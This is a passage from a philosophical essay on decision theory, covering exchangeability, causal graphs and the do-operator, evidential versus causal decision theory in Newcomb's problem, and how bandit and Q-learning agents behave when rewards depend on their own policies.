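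In *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* (a 1979 report, published as a journal article in 1981), Lindley and Novick treated this step as central to statistics. They held that inference always goes from data on some units to a further unit, and that we have to judge whether that unit is exchangeable with the others. Their main example involves 80 patients, half of whom received a treatment.

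| Recovered | Treated | Not treated |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Everyone | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

Treated patients did better overall, but treated men did worse than untreated men, and treated women did worse than untreated women. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happened because the doctor mostly treated men, who were more likely to recover anyway. Lindley and Novick judge a new patient exchangeable with the others only given treatment and sex. If the patient's sex is unknown and equally likely to be male or female, the probability of recovery is 40% with treatment and 50% without, so the patient should go without.

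They then apply the same numbers to a different example, in which the treatment becomes a white variety of plant, no treatment a black variety, men tall plants, women short plants, and recovery a high yield. Now the grower should choose the white variety, which has a high yield 50% of the time. The grower cannot decide to plant a white seed that will grow tall. Height is partly a result of the variety, so the grower should judge a new plant exchangeable in yield and height together, given its variety.

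The numbers are identical but the right choices are opposite, so frequencies alone can't determine which judgement of exchangeability to make. Lindley and Novick chose not to use "the language of causation" because they thought nobody had defined it well enough, a decision that Pearl later remarked on. Yet they draw a causal distinction when they say that the relevant factors are those that exist before someone assigns the treatment, not those that the assignment influences.

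Christensen offers a rule that doesn't mention causes. Under this rule, you can base a choice only on variables you have already observed. This explains why a grower can't use height, but not why sex should matter for a patient whose sex nobody has observed.

### The extra condition

Saarela and colleagues state precisely what a comparison between two acts requires. To predict the result of another treated patient, it is enough that treated patients are exchangeable with one another. To say what treatment does, one also needs a symmetry between treated and untreated patients. Let *j* be a patient who received the treatment and *m* one who didn't. Write Y(1) for the result a patient would have with treatment and Y(0) for the result without it. For all results *y* and *z*, it must be the case that

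Cr(Yⱼ(1) = *y* and Yₘ(0) = *z*) = Cr(Yₘ(1) = *y* and Yⱼ(0) = *z*),

where both credences are conditional on *j* having been treated and *m* not. In other words, swapping the two patients' treatments would make no difference to what we should expect from the treated patient and the untreated one.

The condition fails if sicker people are more likely to seek treatment. In their example, HIV patients with low counts of a certain immune cell are more likely to start therapy. Comparing only patients with similar counts may restore the symmetry, if the count captures everything relevant to both the decision and the outcome. Assigning treatment at random guarantees it. Without randomisation, Saarela and colleagues say, one can usually make the judgement only "on a subjective basis". Lindley and Novick likewise thought randomisation useful but not essential, because a careful doctor could choose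 an allocation that seems unrelated to anything else that matters. However, other people are more likely to trust a random allocation.

Another version of the condition comes from extending de Finetti's theorem to pairs of acts and results. Let *x* be 1 if someone pressed in a given round and 0 if not, and let *y* be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Guo, Tóth and colleagues (2022), in *Causal de Finetti*, require two things of an endless series of such pairs:

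- The pairs are exchangeable.
- Once the agent knows who pressed in the first *n* rounds, learning who won in those rounds tells her nothing about whether anyone will press in the next one. This holds for every *n*.

They prove that her credences must then have the form

Cr(acts and results) = ∫∫ ∏ p(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, ψ) p(*xᵢ* | φ) dμ(φ) dν(ψ),

where the product ∏ covers all rounds *i*. She reasons as if one unknown quantity, φ, determined how often people press, and another, ψ, determined how often they win with and without pressing. Learning about either tells her nothing about the other.

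This separation makes it possible to say what happens when someone intervenes on an act. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Finetti*, replace the usual process behind that act with a fixed value and leave ψ alone. The probability of a win if someone sets *x* to 1 is then

∫ p(*y* = 1 | *x* = 1, ψ) dν(ψ),

with ν updated on whatever rounds the agent has already seen. For the agent who saw 8 wins in 10 presses, this gives 0.75 again. If she had known ψ from the start, the earlier rounds would have taught her nothing about the next one.

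However, the two conditions on her credences aren't enough to make 0.75 the right number to base a choice on. Suppose she already knows that each customer is equally likely to get either model, and exactly how tempting and how generous each model is. Past wins then give her no evidence about who will press next, so both conditions hold. The formula gives pressing a 38% probability of winning, although half of the customers would win if they were all made to press.

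Guo and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that nothing hidden affects both the act and the result within a round. The agent must make this causal assumption too, or have some way of measuring the hidden factor. She must also hold a second causal belief, that her own decision works like their intervention, changing whether she presses without changing ψ.

### Can credences capture causal judgements too?

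Jeffrey hoped to rebuild chance from degrees of belief. In *Decision*, he suggests that an agent treats A as promoting B if her credence in B is higher given A than given not-A, and if these conditional credences stay constant as her credence in A changes. He calls this constancy "rigidity".

He applies this to a smoker who thinks a gene causes both smoking and cancer. Her credence that she has the gene is 0.3. Given the gene, her credence that she will continue smoking is 0.9 and her credence in cancer is 0.2. Without the gene, they are 0.5 and 0.01.

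| | Credence in cancer if she continues | Credence in cancer if she quits |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure about the gene | 0.093 | 0.025 |
| Certain she has it | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Certain she doesn't | 0.01 | 0.01 |

While she is unsure whether she has the gene, her credence in cancer is higher given smoking than given not smoking, but the two are equal once she is certain either way. Her credences in cancer are therefore rigid conditional on the gene but not on what she does. So she treats the gene as the cause of cancer and smoking as only a sign of the gene.

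Jeffrey uses the same idea to argue that Newcomb's problem is not a real decision problem. If the agent's credences about the prediction given her choice, and about her choice given the prediction, stay fixed, they determine how likely she is to take both boxes, so deliberation cannot change that probability.

Rigidity shows how a causal judgement could consist in credences, or at least in how an agent expects them to change, but it doesn't show that the judgement is right. If the smoker had never thought of the gene, her credences about cancer given smoking might have been rigid, and she would have treated a harmless habit as dangerous.

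### Does exchangeability need chance to justify it?

A realist about chance can accept the theorem and still ask why anyone should have exchangeable credences. The obvious reason to ignore the order of the results is that the machine has the same chance of paying out every time. Without a belief like that, exchangeability looks arbitrary.

It is also a strong commitment. Suppose the first 1,000 presses alternate perfectly between wins and losses, ending with a loss. The open-minded agent's credence that the next press will win is still 501/1,002, or one half, though someone who noticed the pattern would expect a win. In a related complaint from 1972, quoted in *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022), the statistician Oscar Kempthorne asked whether it was "practically realistic" to treat schools as exchangeable when records show that they differ widely.

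Subjectivists can answer that exchangeability describes what the agent knows, not how alike the schools are. If she knows which schools have poorer pupils, she should treat schools as exchangeable only given that information. If she knows that the schools differ but not how, she has no reason to expect more of one than of another, so exchangeable credences are still appropriate.

She can also learn a pattern if she gives it a little credence in advance. Suppose her credence is 0.01 that the results will alternate, starting with a win, and that otherwise her credences are exchangeable as before. After 20 alternating results, she should be more than 99.99% sure that the pattern is real. Her overall credences are not exchangeable, but they still don't involve chance.

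A realist about chances still has to make all of these judgements. To conclude that every press has the same chance of winning, the realist has to decide that the presses are alike in every way that matters, just as the subjectivist did before treating them as exchangeable. The realist can say that a fixed chance explains why the proportion of wins settles down, but for roulette wheels, the dynamics and a smooth spread of initial speeds explain it just as well. The realist's explanation is more persuasive for events such as radioactive decay, if no hidden mechanism determines when they happen.

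Nor does a belief in chance tell the agent whether her own next press is like the customers' presses.

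## Causal models and interventions

To tell whether past presses are a good guide to her own, the agent needs to know why people pressed. Statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists use causal models to represent this kind of information, and some philosophers have used these models to reformulate CDT. Their version, interventionist decision theory, weighs each outcome by its probability if someone intervenes to make the act happen.

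### A misleading record

Suppose the machine is in a good state in half of all rounds and in a bad state in the other half. Pressing wins with probability 0.8 in the good state and 0.2 in the bad one. Not pressing wins with probability 0.3 in either. The prize is still $100, but a press now costs $25. Past operators could see a lamp that was lit in 90% of good rounds and 10% of bad ones, and they pressed exactly when it was lit. The agent can't see the lamp. On average, 1,000 of the operators' rounds would look like this:

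| State | Rounds with a press | Wins | Rounds without a press | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 450 | 360 | 50 | 15 |
| Bad | 50 | 10 | 450 | 135 |
| Total | 500 | 370 (74%) | 500 | 150 (30%) |

If the agent takes her own prospects from the bottom row, pressing is worth 74 − 25 = 49 and not pressing is worth 30. But the operators did well because they mostly pressed in good rounds. If someone had pressed in all 1,000 rounds, there would have been about 400 wins in the good rounds and 100 in the bad ones, or 50% overall. Pressing is therefore worth 50 − 25 = 25 to her, so she should not press the button.

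Statisticians call this confounding, because the state influenced both what people did and how it turned out. Under EDT, this agent's credence in winning given that she presses should also be 0.5, not 0.74, because she can't see the lamp and so her press is no evidence about the state. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, distinguishes "naive" EDT, which uses observed correlations uncritically, from sophisticated versions that in effect hold the confounders fixed.

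### Graphs and the do-operator

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable that it directly influences, and no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. In the machine's graph, the state influences the lamp, the lamp influences whether the operator presses, and pressing and the state both influence whether the round wins:

State → Lamp → Press → Win, and State → Win

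Under the causal Markov condition, once we know a variable's direct causes, it is independent of every other variable except its own effects. So if we know that the lamp was lit, learning the state tells us nothing more about whether the operator pressed. The condition is only plausible if the graph includes every common cause of its variables. It lets us write the probability of a whole round as a product with one factor for each variable:

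P(state, lamp, press, win) = P(state) × P(lamp | state) × P(press | lamp) × P(win | state, press)

An intervention sets a variable from outside. The do-operator represents this by deleting every arrow into the variable and fixing its value. For do(press), we remove the factor P(press | lamp) and keep the others. *Interventions and Conditional Probabilities* (Hausman, 2010) says that intervening changes the probability distribution, whereas conditioning takes it as given.

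Adding up what is left of the product over both settings of the lamp and both states *s* gives

P(win | do(press)) = Σₛ P(win | press, *s*) × P(*s*) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

This is the adjustment formula. The ordinary conditional probability weights by P(*s* | press) instead. Nine tenths of the recorded presses were in good rounds, so it equals 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

The formula works only if the variables account for everything that links the act to the outcome other than the act's own influence, and don't include effects of the act. This is why adjusting for sex was right for Lindley and Novick's patients, but adjusting for height was wrong for their plants. The record also has to include the act at every value of the variables. Someone who had recorded the lamp but not the state couldn't adjust for the lamp, because nobody ever pressed while it was off.

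If the two states are the dependency hypotheses, the adjustment formula gives the same 0.5 as Lewis's expected chance. It also agrees with imaging, which moved credence to the worlds where the agent presses without changing the total credence in each model of machine. Huber's *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning* proves that the two methods agree for all causal models without loops.

### Uncertainty about the graph

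Judea Pearl's decision rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, weighting the utility of each outcome by P(outcome | do(act)). The agent needs a causal graph to calculate these probabilities, and she may not be able to tell from the record which graph is right. Suppose the operators wrote down only presses and wins. Their totals would fit the graph above, but would fit equally well if there were no states and pressing won 74% of the time. More rounds of the same kind wouldn't help her choose between these explanations.

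If *q* is her credence that there are no states, pressing is worth

100 × [0.74*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*)] − 25 = 25 + 24*q*.

Not pressing is worth 30 on both graphs, so she should press only if *q* is above 5/24, or about 0.21.

*Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making* (Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante 2019) argues that an agent who satisfies Savage's conditions on rational preference must choose as if she were averaging the intervention probabilities of several causal models, weighted by her credence in each. But the paper adds an axiom that choosing an act amounts to intervening on a variable in the true model. The causal part of the conclusion depends on this axiom, which EDT's defenders would dispute.

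### Choices as interventions

Glymour and Meek proposed in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that EDT and CDT agree on how to calculate expected utility but disagree about whether the agent should condition on an event, such as taking one box, or on an action to bring that event about.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice and the prediction are correlated because her disposition influences both. Glymour and Meek add another cause of her choice, her intervention, which nothing else in the graph influences. The intervention and the prediction share no cause and neither affects the other, so they are independent by the Markov condition. The million is therefore equally likely whether she intervenes to take one box or both, and intervening to take both is worth $1,000 more, even under EDT's formula.

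An agent who trusts the predictor should doubt that she is intervening, because an intervention would be unpredictable. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern gives the interventionist's answer, which is that only interventions are genuine choices and norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, the agent should ignore the possibility that she isn't intervening, however likely it is.

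Schwarz objects to this in a blog post, *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*. If the agent's disposition fully determines her choice, there may be no other cause to count as an intervention. A robot could be like this and still have decisions to make. Suppose instead that random electrical fluctuations in her muscles sometimes make her take one box. These fluctuations are interventions in the technical sense, since they are independent of the prediction, but she doesn't control them. It would be odd for her to judge an option by what would follow if they caused it.

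### Chances or credences?

Glymour and Meek's argument also needs the Markov condition to apply to the agent's credences. Stern argues that the condition constrains only objective probabilities. In his example, you are certain that rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai on 31 July have no causal connection. You have heard from two meteorologists, and you know that one of them is right about the chances but have no idea which. The pessimist thinks each event has a chance of 0.8, the optimist 0.4, and both treat the events as independent.

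Your credence in bad air starts at 0.6. If you then see rain in New Orleans, your credence that the pessimist is right should rise from 1/2 to 2/3, which should in turn raise your credence in bad air to 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4, or about 0.67. The two events are therefore dependent in your credences, even though they are independent under every chance hypothesis you take seriously.

The same thing can happen with an agent's choice. Schwarz makes this point with a smoking example, and his numbers also work for the button. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.5 in each of two causal models, H1 and H2. In H1, the chance that she will intervene to press is 0.9, and the chance that the state is good is also 0.9. In H2, both chances are 0.1. Within each model, whether she intervenes to press is independent of whether the state is good.

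| | H1 | H2 |
|---|---|---|
| Credence before she chooses | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Credence given that she intervenes to press | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance of winning if she presses | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Value of pressing | 49 | 1 |

If she conditions on her own intervention, pressing is worth 0.9 × 49 + 0.1 × 1 = 44.2. Not pressing is still worth 30, so she should press according to Glymour and Meek's method. But pressing does nothing to make H1 true. If she instead weights the outcomes by her credences from before she chooses, pressing is worth 25.

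Christopher Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2015), which extends Glymour and Meek's approach to cases with crystal balls and time travellers, avoids this difficulty by considering only agents who are certain of a single causal model. Their credences then match its probabilities. This simplification is sensible for his purposes, but few agents are ever that certain.

### Constraints on the chances of choices

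*Interventionist decision theory* (Stern 2017) offers one remedy, a variant of Lewis's formula in which the dependency hypotheses are causal models. The agent uses intervention probabilities within each model and weights the models by her unconditional credences. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern looks for a remedy that keeps EDT's formula, because he wants to respect the idea that people should choose whatever they expect to leave them better off.

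He considers two constraints on what counts as a genuine choice:

- **Chance Transparency.** The agent is certain of the chance that she will choose each option.
- **Chance Indifference.** Every option has the same chance.

Transparency deals with the problem of the two models. If both give pressing the same chance, *c*, then pressing is no evidence for either of them. Formally, summing over the models H,

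Cr(press | good) = Σ Cr(H) × *c* × ch_H(good) / Σ Cr(H) × ch_H(good) = *c*,

which is also her credence that she will press, so her press and the state are independent in her credences.

Transparency, meaning that the agent is certain of the chances, doesn't remove every non-causal correlation if the agent has foreknowledge. Suppose an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be born underweight. Smoking could cause this, and so could a more dangerous genetic condition. Given the oracle's news, choosing to smoke would be evidence against the genetic condition, even though smoking can't change the baby's genes. The Markov condition permits this correlation because two independent causes can become correlated once we know their common effect.

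Stern thinks Chance Indifference can help here. The oracle's news raises the chance that she will smoke above 1/2, so if she took it fully into account, she would no longer have a genuine choice. Stern therefore has her suppose that something outside the graph, not her own decision, will make the baby underweight. This supposition gives her no evidence about whether she will smoke.

This case for two-boxing relies on a very restrictive constraint. Most people come to their decisions already inclined one way by upbringing or temperament, and under Chance Indifference those decisions wouldn't be genuine choices. Stern doesn't claim that the constraint is true, and in *Correlation, Causation, and Choice* he says that if it is too demanding, this may be the start of a new argument against CDT's recommendations from within the interventionist approach.

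Stern's chances also differ from Lewis's. By the time the agent decides, the machine's state is already in the past, so on Lewis's account its chance of being good is 0 or 1. But the graph must assign it a probability of 0.5 to represent how the state affected the operators. Stern therefore makes chances relative to a body of evidence rather than a time.

Schwarz at first preferred Lewis's notion. If the contents of the opaque box already have a chance of 0 or 1, a full box and an empty one can have separate causal models. Lewis's formula then recommends two-boxing without any interventions. But in *IDT again*, Schwarz partly withdrew this suggestion. Causal modellers usually assume Minimality, the condition that removing any arrow from a graph would violate the Markov condition. If the box is certain to be empty whatever the prediction, the arrow from prediction to box could be removed,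 so the model violates Minimality. A single model with ordinary probabilities avoids the problem but brings back the correlation between choice and prediction.

### Dawid's regimes

The statistician Philip Dawid reads the probabilities as credences from the start. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Dawid 2020) describes most causal inference as "assisted decision making", in which someone uses data about other cases to choose an act. For each act, she needs a probability distribution over outcomes that represents her uncertainty about what would happen if she performed it. These distributions are hypothetical, not counterfactual, because she hasn't acted yet and so supposes nothing contrary to fact.

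For the machine, let F stand for the regime, or the way in which someone settles whether to press. F = 1 means that the agent presses, F = 0 means that she doesn't, and F = ∅ means that the operators decide as they always did. F has no probability distribution, because it is the agent's to choose. To use the operators' record, she has to assume that some probabilities are the same in every regime. The simplest assumption would be that the probability of winning given a press doesn't depend on F, but that is false here, since it is 0.74 when the operators decide and 0.5 when she does. Two weaker assumptions are enough:

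- The probability that the state is good doesn't depend on F.
- The probability of winning, given the state and whether anyone pressed, doesn't depend on F.

They give her the adjustment formula directly:

P(win | F = 1) = Σₛ P(*s* | F = ∅) × P(win | press, *s*, F = ∅) = 0.5

Dawid doesn't need the arrows to mean anything beyond such assumptions. Nor does he need to say what would have happened in the same round if the operator had acted differently. In *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014), he contrasts his approach with models that give each case a pair of results, one for each act, although nobody can observe both. With the machine's probabilities, the share of rounds that would win whether or not the operator pressed could be anything from 5% to 25%. No record could narrow this range, but the agent doesn't need to know the exact share, because pressing is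 worth 25 and not pressing is worth 30 whatever it is.

Dawid also denies that there is an objective distribution to discover. Someone deciding whether to take aspirin could treat her headache as exchangeable with other people's headaches or with her own earlier ones. She could get a different distribution from each, and neither has to be the true one.

This shows how an agent can use intervention probabilities without believing in chances, but it doesn't settle what she should do in Newcomb's problem. Dawid thinks it is typically reasonable to assume that an act doesn't change the probability of anything determined before the decision. This assumption leads to two-boxing, because the contents of the opaque box are determined before the agent chooses. But he also assumes that an agent's uncertainty about what would happen *if* someone took a treatment matches her uncertainty once she learns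 that they have taken it. In Newcomb's problem, this second assumption gives the million a probability of 0.99 for one-boxers and 0.01 for two-boxers. The two assumptions are compatible for aspirin, but in Newcomb's problem the agent has to give one of them up.

The assumptions the agent at the button must make therefore depend on how she reads the graph's probabilities. If she reads them as chances, she must think that one of her causal models gives the correct values, and her credences in those models must not change with her choice. If she reads them as credences, she can do without chances, but she must judge which of the operators' probabilities apply to her own case. On both readings, she must assume that her decision to press is not evidence of the machine's state.

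## Agents that learn by acting

The agent at the button had to judge whether the operators' record applied to her own press. A learned agent can avoid that question by making its own record. The simplest example is a bandit learner, named after casino slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". Bandit learners come from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science concerned with systems that learn from rewards.

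### Learning the value of a button

Take the machine from the previous section, with its $25 press and $100 prize. The learner can't see the machine's state or the lamp. It stores two numbers for each act, the average reward so far and the number of tries. In each round, it does the following:

1. It draws a random number. In one round in five, it explores by picking an act at random.
2. In the other rounds, it takes the act with the higher average.
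3. It receives a reward and updates the average for the act it took.

The update is

new average = old average + (reward − old average) / *n*,

where *n* is the number of times the learner has taken that act, including this one. The first few rounds might look like this:

| Round | What happens | Reward | Average for pressing | Average for not pressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Presses and wins | 75 | 75 | 0 |
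| 2 | Presses and loses | −25 | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | Presses and loses | −25 | 8.3 | 0 |
| 4 | Explores, doesn't press, and wins | 100 | 8.3 | 100 |

These averages are still unreliable, but after many thousands of rounds they will be close to $25 for pressing and $30 for not pressing, the values calculated from the intervention probabilities. The learner will then leave the button alone in 90% of rounds, although pressing looked worth $49 in the operators' record.

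Without exploration, a learner that lost on its first press would have an average of −$25 for pressing and would never press again, because not pressing always pays at least $0. That does no harm here. But if a press cost $10, pressing would be worth $40, and a learner that had stopped pressing would never get that gain. Exploration also costs an average of $5 per unnecessary press, so many learners explore less as they gain experience.

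### Why random choice works

The operators won 74% of the time because the lamp linked their presses to the good state. The learner's choice depends only on its past rewards and a random draw. If the machine's state in each round is independent of earlier rounds, the learner's choice is independent of the current state. Half of its presses then fall in good rounds, and it wins 50% of the time, as the adjustment formula predicted. Its average reward therefore estimates the result of an intervention, even though the learner has no representation of one.

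Random draws matter more if the machine stays in the same state for long stretches. A learner that responds quickly to recent rewards will then press mostly during good stretches, and its overall record will make pressing look too good, just as the operators' record did. Its exploratory rounds don't have this problem because a random draw decides whether it presses, so they amount to a small randomised trial inside the larger record.

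These draws don't have to be chancy. Computers usually produce "random" numbers from a deterministic formula and a seed, as the slot machine did, so anyone who has both can work out every draw. Such a generator is good enough as long as nothing relevant is correlated with its output. A fixed timetable would be riskier. If the learner pressed in every tenth round and the machine happened to be good in those same rounds, those presses would win 80% of the time. Even a truly chancy device could mislead the learner if the machine's owner saw each draw before setting the state.

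### The probabilities in the proof

Theorists usually prove that such learners succeed by assuming a Markov decision process. This is an environment in which the current state and the act together fix the probabilities of the next state and the reward, and these probabilities never change. Many of the proofs concern Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in the 1980s. It extends the bandit's averages to tasks with several states:

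Q(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) Q(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ maxₐ′ Q(*s*′, *a*′)]

Q(*s*, *a*) is the learner's estimate for taking act *a* in state *s*, *r* is the reward, and *s*′ is the state that follows. The learning rate α controls how far one result moves the estimate, and γ discounts later rewards. When there is only one state, γ = 0 and α = 1/*n*, this is the bandit's update.

The fixed probabilities are part of the theorist's description of the environment. The learner has no estimate of them and no credences about them. The theorist doesn't have to treat them as chances either. They could be her own exchangeable credences, or she could describe the environment without probabilities. Suppose there will be a million rounds, it is already a fact about each one whether a press would win, and a press would win in exactly half. The rounds are then like the balls in de Finetti's urn, and if the learner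 presses in a large sample of them, picked in a way that has no connection with those facts, about half of its presses will win.

Lewis's formula requires only one number for each act and outcome, the expected chance. A bandit learner requires even less, because it combines probabilities and payoffs into one average reward per act. These averages are enough for choosing between familiar acts in a stable environment.

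### When the environment changes

Suppose the learner has pressed 1,000 times, with an average of $25, when the owner repairs the machine. Pressing now wins 80% of the time and is worth $55. The learner's average for pressing will rise above $30 after about 200 more presses, which will take about 2,000 rounds because it presses in only 10% of them. A learner that had stopped exploring would never discover that pressing had improved.

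A constant learning rate helps. If α is 0.1, two presses are enough on average, because the estimate rises from 25 to 28 and then to 30.7. But each win or loss now moves the estimate by about $5, which was the difference between the two acts before the repair. This learner would have kept switching between the acts even if the machine had never changed.

A learner's own habits sometimes change its environment. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an autonomous car that drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random, without other drivers knowing which kind of day it is. Comparing the two kinds of day might favour careful driving, because having fewer accidents outweighs the longer journeys. But if the manufacturer then makes every car careful, other drivers will learn that they can safely cut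 these cars off. Journeys become even longer and some of the safety benefit disappears. The experiment correctly measured the effect of driving carefully on a given day, but it did not measure how other drivers would respond to cars known to be careful.

### Newcomb's problem as a learning task

Now suppose the learner faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly, taking one box with probability *p* in a given round. What it learns depends on what the predictor can foresee.

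Suppose the predictor has read the learner's program and knows *p*, but can't foresee the draw. It fills the opaque box with probability *p*, using a random draw of its own. As long as *p* stays the same, the average rewards are:

One box: *p* × $1,000,000

Two boxes: *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing earns $1,000 more whatever *p* is. Causal decision theory makes the same calculation, but uses the agent's credence that the million is there instead of *p*.

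Suppose instead that the predictor foresees each actual draw and is right 99% of the time. The average payoffs are now $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, as in the evidential calculation, so the learner will come to take one box.

The learner uses the same update rule against both predictors. It looks causal if its draws are independent of what is in the box, and evidential if they aren't. A two-boxer could say that a learner facing a predictor that foresees its draws has mistaken a correlation for an effect, as someone might with the operators' record. But more exploration would not correct the mistake, because the predictor foresees the exploratory draws too. Price would say there is no mistake, since he recommends one-boxing when the predictor would be right even about a coin toss.

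A learner with a pseudo-random generator could face either kind of predictor. Someone with its program but not its seed knows only *p*, while someone with both can calculate every draw. Bell and colleagues think that predicting the probabilities is more realistic for AI systems, and their model assumes that kind of predictor.

In this model, an agent that wants as much money as possible should always take one box. Its average reward per round is *p* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which is highest when *p* is 1. This is consistent with CDT. Setting *p* before the predictor reads it affects what goes into the box, so a causal decision theorist who could choose *p* in advance would choose 1. Once *p* is set, though, taking both boxes in any given round is worth $1,000 more.

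The learner will detect that $1,000 advantage only if it compares rounds with the same *p*. Suppose *p* is 0.9 for 1,000 rounds and 0.1 for the next 1,000.

| | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 rounds | 900 rounds, average $900,000 | 100 rounds, average $901,000 |
| Next 1,000 rounds | 100 rounds, average $100,000 | 900 rounds, average $101,000 |
| All rounds | $820,000 | $181,000 |

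Two-boxing is better in each row, but one-boxing looks far better overall. This is Simpson's paradox again, with the learner's own policy as the confounder. A learner that keeps one running average per act can therefore keep taking one box most of the time. Whenever its average for two-boxing becomes the higher one, *p* falls to 0.1, the opaque box is usually empty, and that average drops again.

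### What a learner can settle on

Earlier, Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, had run standard algorithms on Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma and found that the algorithms reached the solution with the highest expected utility. Other researchers had studied learners that assign a value to each whole policy, and these learners usually end up with the policy EDT recommends. Bell and colleagues were the first to work out systematically what happens to ordinary learners, which assign values to acts, when rewards also depend on the policy.

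Their main theorem concerns learners that, in the long run, almost always take the act with the highest estimated value, and whose estimates become accurate for their policy if that policy settles down. Any policy such a learner settles on must be strongly ratifiable, meaning that it takes only acts that are best for an agent following it. If a different act were better, the learner's estimates would eventually reflect this, and it would change its policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to take both boxes every time, so such a learner can't settle on one-boxing, even though one-boxing earns the most.

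The learner may not settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that always favours the act with the higher average never does this, so its policy can't converge. A softmax learner has a better chance. It takes each act with a probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the act's estimated value and the temperature β controls how strongly the learner favours the act with the highest estimate. Softmax learners were tested on a version of the problem in which being caught in Aleppo is less bad, so that the best policy is to go there two thirds of the time. They reliably found this policy if β fell slowly enough.

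The learners did worse at a form of rock-paper-scissors in which the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning and the opponent copies the learner's probabilities. In simulations, they kept changing their favourite move. The researchers suspect that convergence is impossible in this game, but have proved this only for a more artificial one.

They also study how often a learner chooses each act if its policy never settles. Their conditions allow a learner to take one box in nearly every round of Newcomb's problem, since two-boxing pays badly whenever it becomes habitual. So when the predictor knows only the probabilities, learning by trial and error leads to CDT if the policy settles, but may not if it doesn't.

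An agent's reward can come from an overseer instead of from the boxes. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that tries to maximise the overseer's score, and finds that its choices depend on two decision theories, its own and the one the overseer uses to calculate the score. Suppose the overseer never looks in the opaque box and scores each choice using a fixed credence that the million is there. Two-boxing then always scores $1,000 more, so the agent will learn to take both boxes even if the predictor foresees its draws.

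In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues consider environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it *would* do. An ordinary record of acts and rewards leaves out this hypothetical behaviour.

### Should causal and evidential expectations agree?

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argues that an agent's causal and evidential expectations should be the same for any act it might actually perform. Part of his argument uses causal graphs, in which EDT and CDT differ only if an act is evidence about its own causes. An agent that already knows all the direct causes of its act learns nothing more about them from the act.

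Suppose the agent chooses at random with probabilities it knows, and nothing else influences the act. If it knows *p* is 0.9, its credence that the million is in the box is 0.9 whichever act it draws. One-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $901,000 under both theories, so EDT also recommends two-boxing. This is close to the tickle defence, with knowledge of *p* in place of the smoker's knowledge of her desire.

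The argument assumes that the agent knows the probabilities of its own acts. None of these can be 0, because a credence conditional on an act is undefined if the act has probability 0. The argument also assumes that the randomisation controls the act, which Demski thinks is the hardest assumption to accept. This assumption fails if the predictor foresees the draws, and it can also fail for more ordinary reasons.

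A comment on his blog post *Dutch-Booking CDT* gives an example. An agent can take a left path worth 0 or a right path worth −10, and would normally go left. Suppose that once in a million choices a cosmic ray hits its circuits, which makes it go right and lowers its payoff by 1,000. If the agent also goes right once in a billion choices to explore, cosmic rays cause almost all of its right turns, and its average payoff for going right is about −1,009. If it explores once in a hundred choices, the average is about −10.1, close to the −10 it would get by deciding to go right. So exploration reveals what an act does only if it accounts for most of the occasions on which the agent performs the act, or if the agent can tell the exploratory occasions from the others.

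Demski also argues from learning that a rational agent shouldn't have causal expectations that experience keeps contradicting in the same way. Suppose an agent wins 1 if its coin differs from its opponent's, but the opponent sees its move first and matches it, so the agent always gets 0. If its causal expectations treat the opponent's move as fixed, the agent may keep expecting 1/2 from each play and so refuse a sure payment of 1/4 to stop. A causal decision theorist can reply that the agent is wrong about the causes, because its move influences the opponent's. That is right for this game, but the theorist can't give the same reply if the opponent predicts the move instead of seeing it.

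Demski acknowledges that the learning argument is limited, because experience can correct an agent's expectations only about acts it keeps performing. If the agent never performs an act, its causal and evidential expectations about that act can differ forever.

### Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. Demski's post constructs one from Death in Damascus. The agent expects to escape with probability 1/2 whichever city it chooses. As part of that choice, it can pay 1 for a bet that returns 3 if it survives. By the causal calculation, the bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so the agent accepts. Once it has acted, it is sure that Death is waiting in the same city. The bookmaker then offers it 0.5 to give up 3 if it survives, and it accepts again. It loses 0.5 overall whether it lives or dies.

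Demski later generalized the argument by having the agent bet before it chooses. In Newcomb's problem, for example, suppose the agent thinks it has a 10% chance of taking one box, and the predictor is 99% reliable. Its credence that the opaque box contains the million is 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.108, so one-boxing is worth $108,000 causally and $990,000 evidentially.

- **Before she chooses,** the bookmaker sells her a contract for $2. If she takes one box, she receives whatever it holds minus $108,000, and pays the difference if this is negative. If she takes both, she gets nothing. In advance, the contract is worth 0.1 × ($990,000 − $108,000) = $88,200 to her.
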